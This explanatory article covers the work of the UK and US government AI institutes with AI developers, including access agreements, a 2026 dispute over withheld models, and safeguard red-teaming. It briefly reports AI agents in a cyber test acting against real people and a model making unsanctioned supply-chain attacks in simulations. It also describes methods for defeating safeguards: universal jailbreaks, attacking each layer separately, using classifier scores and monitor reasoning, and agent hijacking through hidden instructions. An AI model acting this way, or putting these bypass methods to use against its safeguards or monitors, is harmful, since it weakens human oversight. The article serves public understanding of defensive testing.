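# Joint Research and Safeguard Testing Between Government AI Institutes and AI Developers

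## Government AI institutes and their work with developers

Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to study the most advanced AI models. Two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also work with a few of the developers that build those models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Government staff attack a developer's safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and report which attacks worked so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. They also write research papers with the developers' employees. Because the institutes also assess these developers' models on the public's behalf, people disagree about whether one body can do both jobs well. Supporters say the state gains knowledge it could not get from outside and users get safer products. Critics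 say public money pays for product testing at some of the richest firms in the world, and the testers grow attached to the firms they test.

### The two institutes

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it now tests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Sunak recalled them saying AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security. He announced the institute that November at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park.

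Ministers set out the role of the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between government, companies and the public. According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would hold no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. AISI therefore cannot license a model, fine a developer, or compel a company to hand a model over. It can publish and persuade, but The New York Times reported that it keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

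The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It remained concerned about models escaping human control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned Parliament in a letter that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* put AISI in the Cabinet Office, and Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported that a minister told the Lords it would belong to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

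Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run the AI Security Institute (AISI) and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, was chair as of May 2026. Jade Leung stepped back from her role as full-time chief technology officer that autumn to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government had backed AISI with £360 million by May 2026, and in October it promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

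AISI's role is widening. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, promised the institute a significant part in shaping technical standards. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors because its earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. AISI resembles those inspectors in its expertise, but unlike them it has no law to enforce. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter he wrote as chair of that parliamentary committee, complained that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

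The American institute is much smaller than its British counterpart, AISI, and has had a rougher time. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By April 2024 it had signed an agreement with AISI to test models jointly, and companies took part voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and under that name it tested companies' safeguards alongside AISI that year. In 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

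The administration hired one director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. No law specifically establishes the centre, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would do so (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

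CAISI, like AISI, began without regulatory powers. ABC News contrasted it with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. Carmakers must meet those standards, but a developer can release a model despite an AI institute's unfavorable findings.

### Three activities under one word

People say that the institutes "test" models, and the word runs together three activities that serve different people.

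Part of the institutes' work is measuring what a model can do when someone pushes it hard, regardless of what its developer intends. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in simulated cyber-attacks and found that it was the second model to complete one of the multi-step simulations from start to finish. Such a result is a warning to government even if the company doesn't act on it. The company may not need to take part in the testing. AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and found that they perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

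Attacking safeguards is a different exercise, in which testers largely assume the model has a dangerous ability and try to find out whether an ordinary user could get at it. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's attack team had broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and gotten hacking tips from it. The team shares its results with the company. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

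In joint research, staff from an institute and a developer run a study and publish it together. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a joint study of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored documents to a model's training data. The results suggested that these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

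AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, groups together capability evaluation, safeguard testing and research on society's resilience to AI, so the three are easy to confuse. They do not raise equal concerns about independence. An institute that only measures a model can remain independent of the firm, but one that has helped repair a safeguard is partly judging its own advice when it later evaluates that safeguard.

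AISI has moved over time towards helping developers strengthen their systems. Its 2023 founding paper made developers responsible for addressing vulnerabilities, though the institute was expected to research possible mitigations. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described the purpose of the safeguard work as "twofold": to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks, and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. It accompanied Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their testing with both institutes.

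### What the testers attack

A developer trains a model on a very large body of text, including any chemistry, virology or computer security it contains. Safeguards are meant to keep users from accessing the dangerous parts of that knowledge. Developers usually use several safeguards together, a combination called a safeguard stack.

The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines reliably. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a written rule. A request that is worded unusually, written in a cipher or another language, or framed as a short story may fall outside what the training covered, and then the model answers it.

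Developers protect a model with classifiers, which are separate and often smaller models that check the traffic and flag or block what looks harmful. One may check the user's message before the main model receives it, while another checks the answer as the main model writes it and cuts it off partway. The developer has to choose how strict a classifier should be. If a service handles 100 million harmless messages a day and its classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, that is 100,000 wrongly blocked messages a day, many of them from nurses, biology students and security engineers. A less strict classifier blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful requests through.

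The outermost layer is account enforcement, in which the company monitors users' behaviour over time and bans accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Bans matter because they limit how many attempts an attacker can make. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack gets past refusal training one time in ten and, independently, past the classifiers one time in twenty, so that one attempt in 200 succeeds. An attacker banned after ten attempts would have about a 5 per cent chance of success, compared with more than 99 per cent for one who can make a thousand attempts. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each failure.

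Classifiers and bans work only on the company's own computers, so they no longer protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this approach on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though a determined user might undo it with further training.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The New York Times watched four AISI staff try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They asked in various ways, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name.

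A jailbreak is a technique for getting past an AI system's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so a wording that extracts one answer fails on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, and testers consider it more serious. Someone trying to make a weapon has dozens of follow-up questions, about suppliers, storage, and why the last batch failed, and would need a new narrow jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and can then be passed to people with no skill in finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

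Developers also give testers access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse requests. Testers use it to measure capabilities because a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores the same as one that can't answer them. They also use it as a baseline for testing safeguards. If a jailbreak extracts an answer that is vaguer or more error-prone than the helpful-only model's answer to the same question, the safeguard still provided some protection.

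### Two readings of the collaboration

The case for working with the companies is that a government has no other way to understand a technology that private firms develop in secret. Most testing of advanced models happens inside those firms, where nobody else can verify the results. A public team with access to internal tools and safeguard details can check claims that outsiders must take on trust. When the team finds a weakness, the company can fix it before criminals exploit it, which makes the public safer without waiting for a law. The officials involved can also tell ministers which of a company's assurances to believe.

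A hostile critic would first object that the public pays for testing that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could fund themselves. Scarce specialists on public salaries find flaws in the companies' systems, but taxpayers get no share of the gain and no power to stop a release. The testers also depend on the companies for access, hire from them and publish with them. Even if everyone acts in good faith, such an institute could, over some years, come to see risk as the firms do and hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass them.

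The institutes and the developers do have ties. OpenAI has asked US policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Sunak, who founded AISI, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that advises on such appointments noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector while in office. These ties are not evidence that anyone softened a finding, and AISI does publish findings unfavorable to its partners. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

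Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the institutes' testing. If the companies would have found and fixed the same faults with their own staff or hired testers, the public has paid for a service to them and gained little beyond what its officials learned. If the companies would have missed those faults, or found them and released the model anyway, the money looks well spent. Whether working closely with developers has biased the institutes' judgement is a separate question, and harder to settle, because the evidence would be in reports that an institute toned down or never published.

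## How institutes get access to models, and how they can lose it

AISI and CAISI cannot compel developers to share closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, so they test these models only by agreement. The developer decides which models to share, how early, for how long and in what form, and it can change its mind. In September 2026 the US government asked two of AISI's main partners to hold back their new models until American agencies had looked at them, and at least one complied.

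### What a developer grants

Testers can be given different levels of access to a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, urges developers, testers and policymakers to use the same three names for these levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. White-box access lets the tester examine the weights and the computations inside the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as reading the model's written reasoning or using a helpful-only version.

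Access terms vary. In one example from outside government, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator in the United States, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave it ten business days with the model, through the API that business customers use, and let it see the model's reasoning. METR ran only a few tests in that time and relied more on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

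A developer working on such terms can refuse any part of them. It can share the public version but withhold the helpful-only one, or share nothing this time, and it can release the model without waiting for the results. The timing matters a great deal because a developer can fix a weakness more cheaply, and with less harm done, before release.

Companies have reasons to give institutes access. Microsoft gives one in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's own agreements. Microsoft tests its models itself, but it says that testing for national security risks takes expertise that only the institutes and the agencies around them hold. This is plausible, because a company that wants to know whether its chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work needs people who are allowed to know the answer, and most of them work for governments.

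### The agreements from 2024 to 2026

AISI's access to models was patchy at first. Research Professional News reported that in May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the institute's staff but called it a "major concern" that they could not access developers' future models.

The first formal American agreements followed that August, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's announcement, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. In Britain, AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 through a new research memorandum.

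A second round of American agreements came in May 2026, when CAISI signed with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Microsoft signed with AISI at the same time. Google DeepMind's and xAI's new agreements were only with CAISI, though IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reads as if all three companies had signed with both institutes. Microsoft agreed with CAISI to develop shared datasets and procedures for attacking models in a systematic, repeatable way. With AISI, it agreed to research society's resilience by studying how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations.

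The public knows these agreements mostly through announcements. NIST announced the 2024 memoranda without publishing their texts. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a few sentences long and lists the subjects of the work but no terms. Neither it nor Microsoft's post specifies how many days before release the testers get a model, what kind of access they get, or whether the company can object to publication. The memoranda that the British government signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 are public and cover investment and government use of AI as well as security research, but they are statements of intent without legal force. So when a company withholds a model from testers, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken a promise.

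### The withheld models of September 2026

Five months before the trouble, voluntary access looked like a great success. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from general release. AISI was among the few organisations that got to test it, according to the law firm Wiggin, and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Within days, two ministers used the finding to warn business leaders in an open letter (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted Liz Kendall, one of the ministers, on how many other countries now wanted to learn from AISI.

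The US government had noticed the same capabilities. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the two developers' new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

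On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser ones, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic rated the pair's overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released. METR had tested Mythos 5.1 before the launch, but AISI had not. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-launch testing. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks"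 as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The next day, Stan (2026) summarized what was known in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official had told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, "because they're American companies". A British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with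 the US government to widen access quickly.

Reporters only partly established which models were affected. Mythos 5.1 certainly was, since Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked it. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also covered three models that the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed withholding these models from AISI.

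The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. The Telegraph also reported that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

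Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the gap at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The real gap was longer, because Anthropic had already left AISI out when it released Mythos 5.1, 40 days before the reversal became public. Nobody has reported the date of the original request.

Losing access probably hindered AISI less than it would have at another time. In August the institute had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test, and it paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for most of September it could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even with access to the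 model. It could still have attacked the safeguards or tested what the model knew about biology.

### Why a request was enough

As far as anyone has reported, the White House gave no legal order. Butcher writes that it "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico's sources and Reuters both describe a request. The companies' cooperation with AISI was also voluntary, so Anthropic chose between two requests and followed its own government's.

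Earlier in the year, Stan notes, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and both companies had learned from the June and July restrictions that Washington could hold up a launch. Britain had nothing comparable to threaten or offer. AISI therefore needs the goodwill of both the company and its home government, and either can end the arrangement without breaking a law. Depending on a company can put pressure on a tester's judgement, as may depending on a foreign government.

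The American reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, it makes sense to patch those networks before sharing the model, even with an ally. But if the American review ends on launch day, AISI gets access too late for its testing to affect the release. The official's claim that this had been policy for "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to the first Mythos in April.

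AISI also falls between two categories. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, which want to see a model first, for independent evaluators, who check its safety, and for cybersecurity researchers, who use models for defence. AISI presents itself to companies as an evaluator, but the White House treated it as a foreign government, while METR, an American non-profit, got access to the model.

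### Whether legal powers would give better access

The European Union, by contrast, can compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through experts it appoints, and demand access to them, including to source code. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company that refuses the Commission risks a penalty regardless of its home government's wishes. But the Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. In September, the Commission could probably have demanded access to the model behind Fable 5.1, provided Anthropic was selling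 it in Europe, but only after the launch. AISI can get access before a launch if everyone involved is willing.

AISI has not asked for powers of this kind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's story, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to help industry settle on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. On the same day, Narayan was due to warn in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. A minister can say that more easily than an institute that needs access to the companies' models.

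There is a decent argument for AISI's position. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and the company's lawyers will make sure testers get nothing more. Much of what METR found useful, such as the questionnaire and the conversation with an employee, would be hard to write into a law. Voluntary access can also come very early. AISI tested the first Mythos while the public had no access to it.

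Voluntary cooperation broke down over the model with the strongest cyber abilities, which public testers have the most reason to examine. A legal minimum also wouldn't prevent companies from giving more access. Banks must by law open their books to their supervisors, and they still talk to them informally all the time. It will be unclear whether AI companies would do the same or give only the minimum until the Commission has used its powers for a while.

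The British Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Burnham should keep that promise. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". They listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in the British system. They also noted that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

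That last point limits what a British law could do. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if Washington then repeated its September request, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to defy one of the two governments or launch late in Britain, and launching late would be easiest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that only legislation could give AISI a right of access to models, but they have more hope for work that doesn't need early access, such as building up Britain's private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do.

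## How a government team tests a company's safeguards

Once a developer has agreed to give an institute access to its safeguards, government staff attack them and report what got through, the company fixes the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. Most public knowledge of this work comes from the companies. OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025. The government side added little. The AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, as did CAISI's parent agency, NIST, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). System cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside new models, supply some of the numbers missing from the posts.

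### What OpenAI handed over

AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT Agent is a version of the chatbot that can browse the web, run code and act on websites for its user. AISI tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied the harmful questions for the testers to use, and its policies defined misuse. The tests could therefore show whether the safeguards enforced OpenAI's policy, but they were a poor way to find out whether the policy prohibited the right things.

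Besides refusal training and account bans, OpenAI used a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biology conversations. The reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set, and about a third of the content it flagged in that set was acceptable.

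AISI received prototypes of these safeguards, helpful-only models, and OpenAI's internal policy text on biological misuse. It could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning the monitor writes out before it reaches a verdict. OpenAI switched off some safeguards on request so that the testers could examine the others separately. It also turned off account bans, which would have ended the testing quickly. When OpenAI put two days of traffic from its red-teaming through the normal enforcement process, its staff banned every active tester.

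Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI much the same, along with a list of vulnerabilities it already knew about and live access to its classifiers' scores. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, but neither company mentions this.

### How the testers search

An outsider who attacks a chatbot usually learns only that the attempt failed, not whether the refusal came from the model, a filter on the question or a filter on the answer. A tester who can switch the layers off separately can find out which one blocked the attempt. Suppose a system has three layers, and for each layer one of twenty known techniques works. An outsider who has to beat all three at once faces up to 8,000 combinations. The tester can work on each layer separately, in at most 60 attempts, and then combine the techniques that worked.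 Real layers interact, so the reduction is smaller in practice, but it is still large.

Classifier scores help in a similar way. A classifier typically scores each message for how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Testers who see only "blocked" can't tell how close an attempt came, but if they see the score fall from 0.99 to 0.80, they know to keep going in that direction. The monitor's written reasoning helps even more because it explains why a message passed. The policy text keeps testers from wasting days on material that the company is willing to provide.

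Testers use helpful-only models for practice as well as for comparison. Anthropic let the testers develop attacks on an unprotected model and then refine them against increasingly strong protection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes the comparison in its own red-teaming. Participants look for one method that gets the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader checks each answer against a list of details, and an answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the points that the unprotected model's answer earns. A method that produces harmful answers to more than five of the questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

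AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity, and it searched for weaknesses by hand and with automated tools. A determined team will usually find one, so the useful result is how hard it had to work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, and it therefore has each red-teamer's results plotted as a curve of the effort needed to evade them. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally.

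### From report to repair

During the summer of 2025, AISI and OpenAI's technical staff met about once a week, without a fixed schedule. AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard, and AISI tried again. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration of the system so that AISI could follow up on a finding. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in total.

OpenAI described in the system card how it triages flaws in the launched product, and it probably handled AISI's reports similarly. A dedicated team checks that it can reproduce the attack and that the automated systems missed it. The team then patches those systems, fixes any gaps in the policy and the safety tests, and decides whether the model needs retraining.

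OpenAI fixed some of the problems with ordinary engineering changes to the product. For others, it corrected how the software enforced its policy, without changing the policy itself, or further trained classifiers that had failed to recognise something. AISI also tested the complete product as a user would encounter it, and found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave without the monitor checking it. Testing the model or the monitor alone would probably have missed these errors, because each could work properly while some traffic bypassed the monitor.

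The published counts differ because they cover different things. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent system card, dated 17 July, reports four rounds of testing and patching, in which AISI found seven universal attacks and OpenAI patched them all. The first tests were on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too. "More than a dozen" counts reports of every kind up to August. The 179 submissions in the system card came from a separate campaign by 16 specialists in OpenAI's own red-teaming network who have biosafety-related PhDs.

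According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the results of most of them, but one jailbreak evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it wrote the card, and released the model with that work unfinished. The company said that anyone developing this attack on an ordinary account would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned.

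### Testing the fix

Testers have to return after a repair because it can be too narrow. A classifier trained on examples of one attack may recognise that attack but miss a close variant. OpenAI kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and measured its monitor against them, which guards against old weaknesses returning. But testers have to search again to find out whether attackers can get around the repair.

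A government team doesn't always get to retest safeguards after a company updates them. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a universal jailbreak in 2026, OpenAI updated them several times. But AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other external testers had found and verified. That is some reassurance, but AISI might still have been able to adapt its own attack to the new version. For a retest, the company needs to deliver a correctly configured system while there is still time to act on the result.

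### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In its July 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI acted as an outsider attacking an innocent user, whereas AISI had acted as a malicious user seeking forbidden help. An agent logged into someone's accounts is worth hijacking, and attackers can try to do so by hiding instructions in material the agent will read.

CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

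At first the flaws seemed harmless because OpenAI's other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. CAISI then found a way to combine the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

According to OpenAI's own post, CAISI first thought the flaws were unexploitable, then doubted its own conclusion. CyberScoop attributed that first conclusion to OpenAI's engineers, which made it seem that the government had corrected a complacent company. OpenAI's version is the better evidence because CyberScoop was summarising the post.

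The repair probably took only one business day because of the kind of flaw. Engineers can often fix a conventional software flaw by changing some code, but when a classifier misses a disguised request, they need to train it on new examples and then check that it hasn't started blocking harmless users. OpenAI gave no repair times for AISI's reports.

### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's work with the institutes began as consultation and became continuous testing. Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic uses these classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks, and trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is harmful. The institutes tested before and after release, and were in touch with Anthropic every day during critical phases.

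The testers found that planted statements could mislead the early classifiers, and that harmful requests disguised in various ways got past them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. The testers also built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and it turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods. The company decided that blocking only this attack would leave a class of similar ones open, so it restructured the safeguard.

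Anthropic didn't describe the new structure in its post. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, described a redesign that fits the account, but they presented the weaknesses as findings of the company's own further testing and did not credit the institutes with the change. In the older design, one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's answer without seeing the message, so the second sometimes lacked the context to identify what the answer was about. The new classifier reads the answer, as the model produces it, together with the message that prompted it.

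Anthropic's red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new design's rate was about half the old one's, though two discoveries are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier also cost about 50 per cent more to run. Anthropic offset this by adding a smaller, cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. Government testers can show that a design is weak, but the decision to redesign stayed with Anthropic because a company has to pay to run the replacement on every message it handles.

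### What insiders find that outsiders miss

OpenAI had several groups attack GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and its system card for the model allows a rough comparison between them.

| Testers | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology PhDs | The API | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with information of practical use, all of which the monitor would have blocked |
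| Participants on the testing platform Gray Swan | The platform's interface | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports; of 60 examples that OpenAI reviewed, none was a real harmful answer that the monitor would have missed |
| FAR.AI, a non-profit research group | The API | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitor, which made the answers much worse |
| AISI | Prototype safeguards, policy text and the monitor's reasoning | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

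Only AISI got past all the safeguards with a confirmed attack. Its access surely helped, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because AISI had also been studying OpenAI's safeguards since May and may have had better attackers or more time.

OpenAI acknowledged that this access let AISI uncover some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to reach. By the end of the engagement, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so OpenAI's usage monitoring would probably have caught and banned an ordinary user before the attack worked. A sceptic could fairly ask why public effort should go to flaws that criminals are unlikely to reach.

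A safeguard ought to hold even against someone who knows how it works, because staff leave, documents leak and patient attackers work things out. Bans are also less reliable than they look, since an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, which OpenAI lists among the abuses it has to plan for. Still, the number of flaws found by testers with inside access is a bad measure of how exposed a product is. Testers who could see the monitor's reasoning found seven universal attacks, but the public might not have been able to find all seven.

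Researchers without a contract or an agreement work under much worse conditions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has both experience of the problem and a stake in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw the bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay outsiders who report flaws, as a useful strategy. Anthropic regards bounties and expert teams as complementary, with bounties bringing in many varied reports and expert teams finding the subtle problems.

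### A safeguard that government helped to build

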